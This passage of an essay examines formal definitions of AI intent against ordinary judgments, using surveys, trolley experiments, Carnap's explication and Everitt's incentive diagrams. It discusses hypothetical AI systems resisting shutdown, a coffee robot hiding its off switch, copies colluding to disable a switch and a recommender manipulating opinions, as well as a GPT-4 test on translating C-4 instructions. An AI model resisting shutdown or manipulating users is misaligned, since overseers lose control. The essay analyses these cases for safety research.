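The last case is Chisholm's nephew, who accidentally runs over his uncle on the way to kill him. Both papers conclude that he did not intend to kill his uncle by running him over, and this seems right.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner explain this by saying that he would have preferred not to hit the pedestrian. Suppose that he values his uncle's death at 100 and running over a stranger at -50, and thinks there is one chance in a million that the pedestrian is his uncle. Hitting the pedestrian is then worth almost exactly -50, and staying on the road is worth 0. He already had a better option, so the minimal set is empty again. The rule therefore implies that he intended nothing by hitting the pedestrian, which is the right answer here, though the same rule gives a strange answer about the smoker.

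Ward and colleagues emphasize the nephew's belief that the pedestrian was somebody else. He still had an intention for the future, to kill his uncle when he got to the house, but he never got the chance to act on it.

Neither paper reports asking members of the public about this case, so the definitions have been shown to match only the intuitions of the people who discuss it. The closest evidence comes from Mele and colleagues, whose respondents were quite sure that accidents are not intentional. In one story, Al starts checking his email and his computer crashes. Respondents gave average ratings of about 1.4 both to the statement that he intended to make it crash and to the statement that he made it crash intentionally. But Al did not want to crash his computer, whereas the nephew badly wanted his uncle dead. People readily call immoral acts intentional, so a survey might find some who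 would say the same of what the nephew did.

### Deliberate departures and artefacts

The table separates gaps caused by a choice about what the definition should cover from gaps caused by how someone builds the model.

| Case | Formal verdict | Ordinary judgment | Source of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chairman harms the environment | Not intended | 80 to 91 percent say "intentionally"; 12 to 29 percent say it was his "intention" | Deliberate exclusion of side effects, made worse by the wording "intentionally causes" |
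| Chairman helps the environment | Not intended | 7.5 to 23 percent say "intentionally"; none say "intention" | Little or no gap |
| Bob destroys Alice's car | Not intended | No survey; probably like the chairman's harm | Deliberate exclusion of side effects |
| Chairman who mildly likes the environment helps it | Depends on the effort involved | No survey | Artefact of comparing exact utilities |
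| Man's death on the looped track | Depends on the variables | Cited evidence covers permissibility only | Artefact of the choice of variables |
| Lottery buyer, if the ticket is a good bet | Intends to win | "Hopes" to win | Deliberate for Ward and colleagues; conceded by Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner |
| Lottery buyer, if the ticket is a bad bet | Intends nothing | Has winning as a goal | Artefact of assuming that agents choose what they value most |
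| Nephew runs over his uncle | Not intended | The same, by intuition | No gap |

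## The case for matching ordinary judgments

If a definition of intent conflicts with what most people say about the chairman, one option is to change the definition. The view that we should do so treats descriptive adequacy as the main test. On the most defensible version of this view, large and repeated disagreement counts against a definition unless someone can show that the judgments are mistaken. The definition doesn't have to match every survey answer, since people misread stories and groups of judges differ.

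### A word that already has a meaning

Researchers who define intent for machines check their definitions against the meaning the word already had in ordinary use. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner rejected the simplest definition because it implied that Louis, who plants a bomb to kill two people, intended neither death. The definition was consistent and easy to calculate, and its only fault was that nobody would describe Louis that way.

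Ward and colleagues checked the behavioural version of their definition in a similar way, using OpenAI's language model GPT-4. They told the model that some outcome was already secured and looked at whether its answer changed. In one test, a user fears a heart attack and asks whether to chew aspirin. GPT-4 says to call for emergency help and not to self-treat. If the user adds that an ambulance is on its way, GPT-4 recommends the aspirin. By the definition, GPT-4 intended its first answer to get an ambulance on its way, which sounds right.

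In another test, a user asks GPT-4 to translate French instructions for making the explosive C-4 into English, and it does. If the user adds "I already know how to make C-4", GPT-4 refuses. Because its behaviour changes once the user's knowledge is guaranteed, the definition, applied "naively" as Ward and colleagues put it, implies that GPT-4 intentionally caused the user to know how to make C-4. Few people would accept that. The extra sentence probably made the subject of the text more obvious, and so changed more than the one outcome it was supposed to guarantee. But we can recognise the implication as a mistake only if we already know how people use the word "intentionally".

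If a few authors' intuitions about a case can count against a definition, then the answers of 2,295 people in Germany about the chairman should count too. A defender of the definitions can reply that the chairman's case concerns the word "intentionally", not "intention", and Knobe's results support this. But that reply is also a claim about how people use words, and the evidence for it comes from a survey.

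### How people will read a report of intent

A second argument concerns the people who will read what engineers write about AI systems. Bridewell, in *Taking the Intentional Stance Seriously, or “Intending” to Improve Cognitive Systems*, starts with how people work together. They predict and explain each other's behaviour with folk psychology, the everyday theory of beliefs, desires and intentions. Nobody needs this theory to use a toaster, because knowing what the lever does is enough. A general-purpose machine has too many possible behaviours to predict this way. When the Go champion Lee Sedol played the program AlphaGo, he could not predict its moves from its code, so he had to consider what a rational opponent who wanted to win would do.

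Bridewell objects that formal frameworks use the words of folk psychology in a thinner sense. People who hear that a system intends something expect it to stick to its decision, fit later plans around that decision, be able to report what it is doing, and look for another way if the first is blocked. AlphaGo had the skill to carry out its moves, but by Bridewell's account it treated each move in isolation, without committing to any later one. Bridewell proposes listing such expectations and writing test scenarios for them, much as American road-safety regulators have done for the skills of self-driving cars.

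The counterfactual definitions carry the same risk. If an engineer applies the 2024 definition and reports that the factory system did not intentionally kill the fish, a juror or a safety overseer could easily conclude, wrongly, that the deaths were an accident or that the system had not foreseen them. Ward and colleagues count among their definition's advantages that it lets people describe AI systems in "intuitively understandable language", but this helps only if readers understand the words in the sense the paper defines.

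There is good evidence that people do read machine behaviour in terms of purposes. Gyevnar, Droop and colleagues (2025), in *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior*, showed 54 people short animated videos of traffic and had them write about what a blue car did. There were 14 scenarios, such as a car that brakes sharply when a ball rolls into the road. Half the writers learned that the blue car was self-driving, and the other half read only that it was a car. For each video, they responded to four prompts:

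- describe the car's actions
- explain why it took these actions over others to reach its goal
- explain how the situation influenced it
- describe changes to the scenario that would make it act differently

Another 382 people then rated the 986 usable answers to the last three prompts.

The raters gave slightly higher quality marks to answers about purpose and influence than to answers about changes to the scenario. Whichever prompt the writer was answering, the best predictor of both quality and trust was how much the answer seemed to mention the car's goals, desires or intentions. Even when asked only to describe what the car did, writers used phrases such as "in order to" or "wait to" in 138 of 361 answers. Whether the writer thought the car drove itself made no difference to the ratings.

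The low marks for answers about changes to the scenario don't count against counterfactual definitions. The prompt for those answers produced sentences such as "if there were no pedestrians, the car could have sped up", which describe a circumstance rather than an aim. An engineer can still use counterfactuals to work out what a system was trying to do, and then report the result as a purpose.

The study is limited as evidence about intent because its scenarios showed ordinary driving, and nobody had to judge whether a car did harm intentionally. The cars were also animations with no driving software behind them, so raters could not check whether an explanation was true. They still placed more trust in explanations that mentioned purposes. This adds to the worry about engineers using the language of purpose in a special sense, because readers may well trust the report and misunderstand it.

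However, the argument from communication doesn't settle whether to change the definition or the word. The engineer could report that the system chose the cheap process knowing that the fish would die, but not in order to kill them. Most readers would understand this correctly.

### Foreseeing blame

An AI system that works among people also has to predict how they will judge its actions, and those judgments depend heavily on what people think it intended. Levine, Mikhail and Leslie (2018) give the example of a man who raises his hand and hits a woman who has just stood up. Observers may blame him more if he meant to hit her than if he was only eager to answer a question. Kupfer (2026), in *Mental states*, describes inferences about a wrongdoer's intentions, beliefs and desires as the most direct and best-studied way that ideas about minds affect moral judgment. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner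 intend their own definitions for a similar use. They think agents such as driverless cars, nursing-home robots and software assistants will need some means of evaluating moral responsibility.

A system that assumed people apply the counterfactual definition would predict their judgments badly. It would predict that the town downstream would agree it hadn't killed the fish intentionally, but most of the town would disagree if people judge the system as they judge the chairman. To predict these reactions, the system needs a model of human judgment, whatever intent really is. But its engineers could still use a different definition to audit its aims. The argument is therefore a good reason to build an accurate model of ordinary judgments, but a weaker reason to use that model for everything.

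### A test with trolleys

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues showed in 2015 that it is possible to measure how well a definition of intention fits people's judgments. Without such a measure, the view would be hard to apply. Their model works out an agent's best plan and the best outcome the agent can foresee from it, then deletes outcomes from the diagram of the decision. If deleting a set of outcomes changes the best plan, and deleting any smaller part of that set would not, the model classifies those outcomes as intended.

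In the standard *side track* case, throwing a switch saves five people and kills one. The agent would still throw it if we deleted the one man's fate, but would have no reason to if we deleted the fate of the five. So the agent intended to save the five and did not intend to kill the man. For the loop case, the model gives the same answer as the 2018 definition does when the collision and the death are separate variables. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues compared these two results only with earlier findings on permissibility.

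They also invented a *side-side track* case, in which one person is on the main track and five are on the side track, but a second switch can send the trolley from the side track onto an empty one. Someone who throws the first switch sends the trolley towards five people, which looks terrible unless we know that she plans to throw the second. Because the model evaluates whole plans, it implies that she intended to save all six. The researchers expected people to find her action permissible, but left the experiment for later.

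Their main experiment concerned a further complication, which is that observers usually don't know what an agent wants. The model therefore includes an observer who sees the action $A$ and works backwards to the agent's intentions $I$, desires $D$ and moral norms $N$ by Bayes' rule:

$$P(I, D, N \mid A) = \frac{P(A \mid I)\,P(I \mid D, N)\,P(D, N)}{P(A)}$$

The term $P(D, N)$ represents what the observer assumes about people in general. In the fitted model, the observer gives a 10 percent chance that the agent wants as many deaths as possible. Otherwise, the observer gives a 5 percent chance for each track that the agent wants the people on it dead.

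A simplified calculation, without the full model's random noise, illustrates how the observer infers intent. Suppose the agent turns the trolley away from five strangers and towards one. Almost everyone with ordinary desires would do this, and only 5 percent of the agents who would do it also want the one man dead. The observer therefore puts the chance that the agent intended to kill him at 5 percent. Now suppose the agent turns the trolley away from one stranger and towards five. Nobody with ordinary desires would do that, so the observer becomes certain that the agent intended to kill them. If the one person on the main track is the agent's brother, there is again an innocent explanation, because the agent may think loved ones matter more. In the fitted model, an agent who follows that norm gives a brother the weight of 30 strangers.

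Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues recruited 100 people online and showed them 11 arrangements of the tracks. Each track held one, two or five strangers, or the brother of Hank, the agent. In every case reported, Hank threw the switch. Participants answered yes or no to whether this was morally permissible, whether Hank did it in order to kill the people on the side track, and whether he did it in order *not* to kill the people on the main track. They also marked on a slider whether Hank more likely believed that all lives should count equally or that only loved ones should count.

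In every arrangement, participants were more likely to think that Hank acted to save than to kill. They were most likely to think he acted to kill when throwing the switch saved no more people than it killed, or when it killed his brother. They found throwing the switch more permissible when it saved more people and killed fewer. The model predicted permissibility from the inferred intention to harm, weighted 0.8, and the net number of lives saved, weighted 0.2. Overall, the model's predictions had a correlation of 0.97 with participants' average answers, and a version with three adjustable parameters instead of five reached 0.95.

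Such a high correlation is impressive, but the model had adjustable parameters, the paper reports no test on new cases, and all the cases involve trolleys. Participants were also asked what Hank did something "in order to" achieve, which is close to what the counterfactual definitions are meant to capture. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a counterfactual model can predict judgments about purpose, but it doesn't show whether such a model can predict when people will say "intentionally".

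### A definition of "intentionally"

In *A simple definition of ‘intentionally’*, Quillien and German (2021) propose that people think an agent brought about an outcome intentionally if the agent's attitude toward the outcome caused it in the normal way. An attitude is the value, positive or negative, that the agent places on the outcome. The normal way is through a decision, in which the agent's attitudes and beliefs together determine which action seems best. Suppose a king's advisers read his brain with a sensor, learn that he would like a bridge, and build one without consulting him. His attitude caused the bridge, but he made no decision to build it, so he did not build it intentionally.

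Much depends on what people count as a cause. A forest fire needs both lightning and oxygen, but people name the lightning as the cause. Quillien and German explain this with a theory in which people imagine different ways things could have gone and notice which factors vary with the outcome. In the alternatives people imagine, lightning varies with fire, while oxygen is nearly always present whether or not there is a fire. People also tend to imagine alternatives that are more normal than what happened, meaning that they are more common and break fewer rules. After a crash at a junction, for example, people imagine the driver who ran the red light stopping, rather than the driver who had a green light.

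This is enough to produce the side-effect asymmetry. Suppose the profit is again worth 10 to the chairman, but the value he places on the environment varies. The table shows how much the programme is worth to him, where declining it is worth 0.

| Value he places on the environment | Programme that harms it | Programme that helps it |
|---|---|---|
| 0, as in the story | 10, so he starts it | 10, so he starts it |
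| 15, as a decent person might | −5, so he declines | 25, so he starts it |
| −15, if he hated it | 25, so he starts it | −5, so he declines |

People expect a chairman to care about the environment, so they compare his actual attitude (first row) with a better one (second row). In the harm story, a better attitude would have prevented the harm, so his actual attitude seems to have caused it. In the help story, he would have started the programme either way, so his attitude seems to have made no difference. If people compared the first row with the third, the asymmetry would reverse. The asymmetry therefore depends on which attitudes people consider normal.

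The definitions built for AI use counterfactuals to test whether the harm was part of the chairman's reason for acting. They keep his values fixed and guarantee the harm or the help. Quillien and German's definition also uses counterfactuals, but it keeps the situation fixed and changes his values, which tests whether the harm came about because he cared so little.

Adding a moral norm to the 2018 definition in the way Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suggest would not make it match ordinary judgments about the chairman. They allow the reference set to include the moral choice, but the chairman's moral choice is to decline the programme, and the definition already compares his action with that.

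In the factory case, Quillien and German's account would classify the fish deaths as intentional if people expect the system to value the fish enough to pay for the expensive process. This is a guess, since Quillien and German tested no stories about machine agents, and it isn't obvious what attitude people think a factory system should have.

### How well the definition predicts

Quillien and German tested their explanation of the asymmetry on 198 people, using a scale from 1 to 9. Participants agreed more that the chairman's not caring about the environment caused the harm (7.2 on average) than that it caused the help (4.4). Their agreement that he acted intentionally averaged 7.3 for the harm and 3.1 for the help. This second gap is wider, so judgments of causation may not account for all of it. Quillien and German also concede that one could have predicted the gap in causal judgments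 without their theory, because researchers have found similar asymmetries in many other judgments, such as whether the chairman *knew* that he would harm the environment.

Quillien and German therefore looked for a prediction that rival theories don't make. In their scenario, two committee members vote to give a professor new computers. Mr. A nearly always votes yes and Mr. B nearly always votes no, so B's yes vote is unusual. Theories of causal judgment predict that people will see B's vote as the more important cause if the request needs both votes, and A's as more important if one vote is enough. Judgments of intentional action followed the same pattern. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants rated B higher than A for intentionally giving the professor the computers when both votes were necessary (5.7 against 5.2), and lower when one vote was enough (4.8 against 5.4). The differences are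 small, and Quillien and German excluded almost a third of the participants for failing checks on attention or understanding. But the reversal is hard to explain if breaking a norm simply makes an action seem more intentional.

Chisholm's nephew had not been the subject of a survey, but Quillien and German tested a similar case. They told 201 people about Alice, who is driving to buy a gun to kill Bob when he steps in front of her car. In one version, she recognises him and steps on the gas. In the other, she doesn't recognise him, brakes too late and kills him. The average rating for "Alice intentionally killed Bob" was 6.8 out of 7 in the first version and 2.8 in the second. Most people seem to share the philosophers' intuition, and the definitions built for AI agree with them on this case. Ratings of whether her desire to kill Bob caused his death also fell, from 6.2 to 3.5.

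The remaining experiments tested the definition on everyday actions, unlikely successes and unusual causal routes:

- For 19 everyday statements, such as "Anne was sweating" and "Anne watered her new plants", one group rated how intentional each event was. Another group rated how far it depended on whether Anne wanted it to happen. The correlation between the two sets of ratings was 0.96.
- In three stories, someone brings about a result that he thought very unlikely. In one of them, a bowler knocks down pins that he believes weigh 200 pounds each. The average rating was 2.2 out of 7 for whether he believed he would succeed and 4.6 for whether he did it intentionally.
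- In an office where brain chips detect that workers would like cooler air, people agreed more that the room got cooler because a worker wanted it to (4.6) than that the worker cooled it intentionally (3.2). When workers had to make a request in their heads, the two ratings were almost equal.

The second result supports Ward and colleagues' decision to let unlikely outcomes count as intended, although an average of 4.6 suggests people were divided or unsure.

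Quillien and German's definition is much harder to apply than the ones built for AI. Whether an action counts as intentional under it depends on which alternatives come to people's minds, and nobody has a complete theory of that. For example, most people say that a poor marksman who kills his aunt with a lucky shot killed her intentionally. His wicked aim should make his desire seem more of a cause and the luck should make it seem less of one, but current models of causal judgment don't predict which effect is stronger. Quillien and German think it would be very difficult to teach the concept to a machine that lacks the human abilities it builds on.

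Matching ordinary judgments therefore requires at least two formal definitions. One like the 2015 model suits questions about what an agent acted in order to achieve, and one like Quillien and German's suits questions about what the agent did intentionally.

### Judgments and what they are about

The main objection to this case is that a model of people's judgments is not a model of what they are judging. A model might perfectly predict, from a stranger's hair and posture, how old people will guess the stranger to be, and still be a bad way to find out the stranger's age. Quillien and German accept this distinction and say they are describing the ordinary concept, not trying to give a philosophical or scientific definition of intentional action.

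In the trolley experiment, suppose Hank turns the trolley towards five strangers because he has mixed up the tracks. Participants who know only what he did will probably infer that he wanted to kill the strangers. A model that reproduces their answer correctly predicts their judgment but is wrong about what Hank wanted.

But Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues' model has one part for what an agent intends, given its desires, and another for what an observer infers about those desires. Only the first part defines intent, and people's answers still test it. If the definition had counted every foreseen death as intended, the model would have predicted that participants who saw Hank save five people would say he acted in order to kill the sixth, but most did not say so. Researchers can therefore correct for observers' ignorance of the facts and still learn from their answers what they take intent to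 be.

The comparison with age also fails because intent has no equivalent of a birth certificate, which can settle how old someone is. Before engineers can search a system for intentions, they have to decide what would count as one, and they start from how people use the word. Even in law, according to *The Phantom Agent*, an article on AI and legal responsibility, intent has never been a simple report on inner mental states.

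This reply is more convincing for some judgments than for others. The chairman announces his attitude, so people who say that he harmed the environment intentionally are not guessing at his state of mind. They may be using "intentionally" in its ordinary sense, in which case a definition of the word should agree with them. Or their wish to blame him may be distorting how they apply the word, in which case a definition that matched their answers would contain the same distortion.

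## The case for defining intent to serve safety

Another way to assess a definition of intent is by how well it helps engineers predict and prevent dangerous behaviour. On this view, disagreement with ordinary judgments matters only where it makes that harder.

This section reconstructs a view that no one who proposed the counterfactual definitions holds outright. Ward and colleagues do claim that their definition is useful as well as intuitive, and the reconstruction combines the claim of usefulness with a method philosophers have developed for improving concepts.

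### Carnap's four tests

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap called the method *explication*, which means replacing a vague concept with a more exact one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology*, the first step is to settle which use of the old concept needs replacing. For example, the logician Alfred Tarski defined "true" as it is used in "true sentence", but not as it is used in "true friend". Carnap then assessed the new concept by its similarity to the old one, exactness, fruitfulness and simplicity.

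*On Strawson's Critique of Explication as a Method in Philosophy* (Pinder, 2018) goes through one of Carnap's own examples, the replacement of "warmer" with temperature. Things that feel warmer usually have a higher temperature, so the concepts are similar. Thermometers make temperature exact. Temperature is fruitful because it appears in laws, such as the one relating the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas. These laws and the rules for measuring temperature are also simple.

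The counterfactual definition does fairly well on similarity if the concept to be replaced is the intention with which someone acts. Its results match most people's judgment that the chairman had no intention to harm the environment. They differ from most people's judgments about smokers and lottery tickets, but Carnap allowed considerable differences where they served a purpose. The everyday concept of fish had included whales, for example, but biologists stopped counting them as fish because the narrower concept was more useful in research. Leaving side effects out of intent may be a change of this kind. But under the definition, a chairman who mildly likes the environment stops intending to help it if the programme takes slightly more effort. Carnap's allowance doesn't cover that difference, because it serves no purpose.

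The definition is exact in that two engineers who choose the same variables, utilities and reference set will get the same answer. But it doesn't specify which ones to choose, and we have seen that the answer can depend on those choices.

Carnap calls a concept fruitful if it lets us state many general laws or theorems. Besides their theorem about actual causation, Ward and colleagues prove that if an agent intends to affect a variable in the 2018 sense, then in at least one setting it intentionally causes that variable's outcome in the 2024 sense.

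Carnap ranked simplicity last, as a way to choose between concepts that do equally well on the other tests. The 2024 definition is more complicated than the 2018 one, but it corrects verdicts the older one gets wrong. Applying it is the greater difficulty, because a model with 20 outcomes has more than a million possible sets of outcomes to guarantee, even before we consider settings. Ward and colleagues concede that checking every relevant set is infeasible.

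A definition can pass these tests and still not be useful for safety. Brun (2016) describes explication as re-engineering concepts for theoretical purposes, as distinct from other purposes. Preventing harm is a practical purpose, so the safety view also needs the broader idea of conceptual engineering.

*Conceptual Engineering and Conceptual Ethics* (Burgess, Cappelen and Plunkett, 2020) collects work on this idea. For Herman Cappelen, conceptual engineering includes both proposing an improved concept and trying to get people to adopt it. Someone who finds a theoretical, moral or political defect in a concept can keep the concept as it is, improve it, replace it for certain purposes or abandon it.

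Sally Haslanger argues that we should improve our concepts in light of our *legitimate* purposes. Her best-known proposal defines a woman partly by her systematic subordination. She intended this definition to help feminists explain and oppose injustice, not to describe what most speakers have in mind.

The word "legitimate" matters for AI too, because a company that wants a clean audit also has a purpose, and a definition of intent that leaves out side effects serves that purpose. Under that definition, the company could truthfully report that its factory system never intended to kill a fish. Those who defend the definition on safety grounds therefore have to show that leaving out side effects helps protect people and doesn't just make companies look better.

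### What an intention predicts

The strongest argument for the definition is that an agent's intentions help predict what it will do when its situation changes. Suppose two factory systems choose the cheap process, knowing it will kill the fish. One aims only to save money, and the other aims only to kill the fish. They have behaved identically so far, but we should expect them to act differently if their situation changes.

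| Change | System that wants the savings | System that wants the fish dead |
|---|---|---|
| A free filter makes the cheap process harmless | Keeps using the cheap process | Looks for another way to kill the fish |
| The other process becomes just as cheap | Has no reason to prefer either | Keeps using the process that kills fish |
| Disease kills the fish first | Keeps using the cheap process | Has no reason to prefer either |

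Under the counterfactual definition, only the second system intended the deaths. But if people judge both systems as they judge the chairman, they may say that both killed the fish "intentionally". From that description alone, an engineer could not tell whether fitting a filter would solve the problem.

The definition only concerns what happens if an outcome is guaranteed. To predict what happens if a route to the outcome is blocked, we need a further step. If an outcome is what makes an action worthwhile, then another action that secures the same outcome should also be worthwhile, as long as its drawbacks aren't too great. This assumes that the agent knows about the other action and can change its plans.

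Ward and colleagues' coffee robot shows why this matters. Suppose delivering a cup of coffee is worth 10 to the robot. To deliver it, the robot has to get the beans, run the machine and stop someone from switching it off. Each of these three steps subtracts 1, so the whole plan is worth 7, and doing nothing is worth 0.

If the robot got the beans and ran the machine but let someone switch it off, it would lose 2 and deliver nothing. If it were certain to stay on anyway, it could skip the resistance and get 8 instead of 7. Under the definition, it therefore intended to stay on. The same reasoning shows that it intended to get the beans and run the machine.

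This verdict doesn't depend on the choice of alternative the way the verdict on the philanthropist did. Suppose we compare the plan only with doing nothing. Guaranteeing that the robot stays on would not be enough, because there would still be no coffee. Guaranteeing all three steps would be enough, but guaranteeing any two would not, so the three steps form a minimal set and the robot still intended each of them.

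Suppose the robot had planned to stay on by locking the kitchen door, and someone removes the lock. Getting the beans and running the machine still cost 2, so any other way of staying on that costs less than 8 is better for the robot than giving up. It might hide or disable the switch. Nobody gave it a goal of self-preservation, but if we know it intended to stay on, we can expect this behaviour. If it had locked the door only to keep out a draught, we would have no reason to expect it to hide.

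There are two problems with relying on this argument. One is that a system can be dangerous without intending any harm. The factory system that aims only for the savings will kill the fish whenever it's profitable. If we know it doesn't intend the deaths, we can conclude that a free filter will work, but not that the system is safe without one. An engineer therefore also needs a record of the harms the system foresees and accepts.

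The other problem is that the definition can miss an aim when someone else would achieve it anyway, as with Suzy's throw at the bottle while Billy waited. Suppose two copies of an AI system both want to disable an off switch, and each knows that the other will do it if necessary. One of them disables it. The switch would have been disabled whatever that copy did, so by the definition the copy did not intentionally cause this. Yet it would still disable the switch if the other copy were removed, and under the safety argument, the definition should predict this kind of behaviour. An engineer could repeat the test with the other copy removed from the model, or treat the two copies as one agent, but the definition doesn't require either.

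### What a diagram can rule out

A mathematical link between intent and instrumental goals supports the safety view. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) formalised such goals as *instrumental control incentives*. Roughly, an agent has such an incentive on a variable if it matters to the agent how its decision affects that variable, with the decision's other effects unchanged.

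In symbols, let $\pi^*$ be an optimal policy, meaning one with the highest expected utility. Write $U_{X_d}$ for the utility the agent would get if the variable $X$ took the value it would have had under some decision $d$, while the agent otherwise followed $\pi^*$. There is an incentive on $X$ if, for every optimal policy, some decision $d$ gives

$$E_{\pi^*}[U_{X_d}] \neq E_{\pi^*}[U]$$

The coffee robot gets a utility of 7 from following its plan. If it followed the plan but was switched off as though it had not resisted, it would lose 3 and deliver nothing, for a utility of −3. Because these utilities differ, the robot has an instrumental control incentive on whether it stays on. The factory system whose utility depends only on the savings has no such incentive on whether the fish live, because its utility is the same either way.

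Everitt and colleagues proved that one can check whether such an incentive is possible by looking in a causal diagram for a path from the agent's decision through the variable to the agent's utility. Intent requires the same path. Ward and colleagues' matching result for intent has two parts, called soundness and completeness.

*Soundness* means that if the path is missing, the agent cannot intentionally cause the outcome. The proof uses the requirement that a set of guaranteed outcomes be minimal. If no arrows lead from the decision to the outcome, the outcome is the same whatever the agent does, so guaranteeing it changes nothing. If no arrows lead from the outcome to the agent's utility, guaranteeing it doesn't affect how well the agent does. In both cases, we could drop the outcome from the set, so a minimal set cannot include it.

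*Completeness* means that wherever the path exists, some choice of equations and probabilities would make the agent intend the outcome. To prove this, Ward and colleagues give every variable on the path a high and a low value, and make each one copy the variable before it. The agent's policy sets the first variable high, which leads to high utility, and every alternative sets it low. If the outcome in the middle of the path is guaranteed to be high, the alternatives also lead to high utility, so the agent intended that outcome.

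Completeness means that any stricter test using only the diagram would miss a possible intention. An agent doesn't necessarily intend everything on such a path, and we need the numbers to find out whether it does.

Soundness is the more useful part for a designer, because it can rule out an intention before anyone knows the numbers. Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with a system that recommends posts and gets a reward when users click. The posts affect users' opinions, which affect what they click. The system may therefore have an incentive to change users' opinions, perhaps by showing posts that provoke strong emotions and make people easier to predict.

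Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding the system for *predicted* clicks instead, using a separately trained model of what the user originally liked. This removes the path from the user's opinions to the reward, so by Ward and colleagues' theorem the system cannot intentionally change anyone's opinions. It still has a reason to recommend posts that the user would like. But the path returns if the predictions include the effects of earlier posts on the user's opinions.

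Even then, the redesigned system could make users' opinions more extreme as a side effect, since the theorem rules out only one reason for causing this harm. The coffee robot is a harder case. It must stay on to deliver coffee, so designers cannot simply remove the path that runs from its decision, through staying on, to the coffee.

Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that diagrams have other limits. Diagrams don't show which of two incentives is stronger, and they are poor at representing causal relationships that change over time. A designer also has to know what causes what, although some of this follows from how they built the system and its objective.

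Ward and colleagues conclude from the shared condition that their notion of intention corresponds to instrumental goals. This is a little too strong. The theorems show that intent and instrumental control incentives are possible in the same diagrams, but an agent can have one without the other. Suppose the plane's owner, who wants the insurance, values the payment at 100 and the deaths at −30, so bombing the plane is worth 70 to him. If he bombed it and nobody died, he would get 100, so he has an instrumental control incentive on the deaths even though he does not intend them.

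We learn from the incentive on the deaths that he would prefer to spare the passengers if he lost little by it and still got the money, and from the intention that he is after the money. Both facts help to predict what he would do, but an engineer who treated the incentive as an intention would wrongly expect him to look for other ways to kill the passengers.

### Does a new definition change the subject?

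The philosopher P. F. Strawson raised the best-known objection to Carnap's method in 1963. He argued that replacing an everyday concept with a scientific one "is not to solve the typical philosophical problem, but to change the subject". He compared it to offering a physiology textbook to someone who sighs that he wishes he understood the human heart.

Pinder argues that Strawson's point is subtler than it first appears. Suppose a plate feels warm to Jessica and cold to Luke. It can't be both, and there seems to be no reason to say that only one of them is wrong, so we might conclude that it is neither. If we talk only about the plate's temperature, which a thermometer can measure, the puzzle disappears. But we still haven't explained what was wrong with the original reasoning, or why it seemed right.

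The chairman's case poses a similar puzzle, since most people say that he harmed the environment intentionally but had no intention to harm it. Calling the harm a side effect doesn't explain how both judgments could be right.

Carnap replied that ordinary language is like a pocketknife, useful for many things but too crude for some. A bacteriologist who needs very thin slices uses a microtome instead, and nobody accuses him of avoiding the problem of how to use a pocketknife. The philosopher Patrick Maher answered that nobody does so because the bacteriologist's problem was never about pocketknives. Strawson was concerned with people who do want to understand the everyday concept.

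This exchange favors the safety view. An engineer who wants to know whether a robot will resist being switched off is in the bacteriologist's position, because the question is about the robot, not the word "intent". Strawson's objection is a bigger problem for Ward and colleagues' other claim, that their definition captures the common-sense concept. It would also be a problem for anyone who used the definition to decide whether the chairman acted intentionally.

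Another reply is that a concept can survive a change in its boundaries, and *The Revisionist's Rubric (2018)* argues that the objection fails if the original concept does survive. One suggestion is that a concept persists if it keeps its function. Haslanger similarly argues that at least some concepts have the function of helping people to coordinate their lives, and that what they cover changes with circumstances. Haslanger's examples include the legal definition of rape, which has changed over time.

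This reply works only partly for intent, because the concept has more than one function. We use it to predict what people will do and to decide how much to blame them for what they have done. The counterfactual definition works well for prediction, but it works badly for assigning blame if people would blame the chairman just as much as someone who set out to harm the environment. Whether the concept has kept its function therefore depends on which function we care about.

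Philosophers still disagree about how well such replies work. Sundell (2020), in *Changing the Subject*, concludes that Cappelen's reply answers the version of the objection that rests on ordinary judgments about whether people are still discussing the same topic, but fails against another version. *Downplaying the change of subject objection to conceptual engineering* (2021) finds the appeals to topic and to function both inadequate. According to *The Old Problem Problem*, Strawson's objection still lacks a fully satisfactory treatment.

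The safety view doesn't need one. McPherson and Plunkett (2024) argue that the reasons for keeping to the same topic can matter more in some contexts than in others. An engineer predicting a robot's behaviour can change the subject as long as readers know, but someone deciding whether the robot's owner deserves blame cannot. Pinder also notes that this part of Strawson's objection applies only when the new concept *replaces* the old one. If we keep both, we can still ask the original question.

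### Avoiding the word "intent"

The word "intends" itself remains a practical worry. Ward and colleagues note that the AI researcher Murray Shanahan has warned against describing AI systems with words such as "believes", "knows" and "intends". They respond that a definition that can be tested against behaviour makes such language precise. That addresses the words' vagueness but doesn't remove their associations. A report that a robot "intentionally resisted being switched off" sounds like an accusation, even if it means only that the robot would not have resisted had it been certain to stay on.

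This worry has some support, because the Germans who called the chairman's harm intentional also blamed him more. This suggests that readers will tend to connect the word with blame, though it doesn't show that the word causes the blame, since blame may lead people to choose the word.

The simplest solution is to use a new term. "Instrumental control incentive" is a good example, because hardly anyone will associate it with guilt. But few people outside the field will understand it, and adopting a technical term means giving up the intuitive language that Ward and colleagues wanted.

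Another solution is to use several definitions and label each one. Carnap did this with probability, using "probability₁" for the degree to which evidence supports a statement and "probability₂" for how often something happens in the long run. He also distinguished two meanings of "confirms". Evidence may make a hypothesis likely, or it may only make it *more* likely than before. Carl Hempel had shown that some plausible assumptions about confirmation together imply that every statement confirms every other. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, this absurd result came from combining assumptions about one meaning with assumptions about the other.

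Someone who reads "not intended" as "accidental" in a report on the factory system makes a similar mistake. The system did not intend the deaths if "intend" refers to what it was trying to achieve. But the claim that unintended harms are accidents is plausible only if "unintended" also means that the system did not knowingly cause them. Separate labels for these two meanings would make the mistake easier to see.

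None of these papers proposes a full set of labels for intent, though Ashton's second category is a step towards one. The table lists four suggested labels, illustrated with the factory system whose only goal is the savings and the plane owner who dislikes killing the passengers.

| Label | Question | Deaths of the fish | Deaths on the plane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aimed at | Did the agent act in order to bring this about? | No | No |
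| Foreseen and accepted | Did the agent expect this and act anyway? | Yes | Yes |
| Incentive to control | Would the agent do better or worse if only this were different? | No | Yes |
| Intentional in the ordinary sense | Would most people say the agent did this intentionally? | Probably | Probably |

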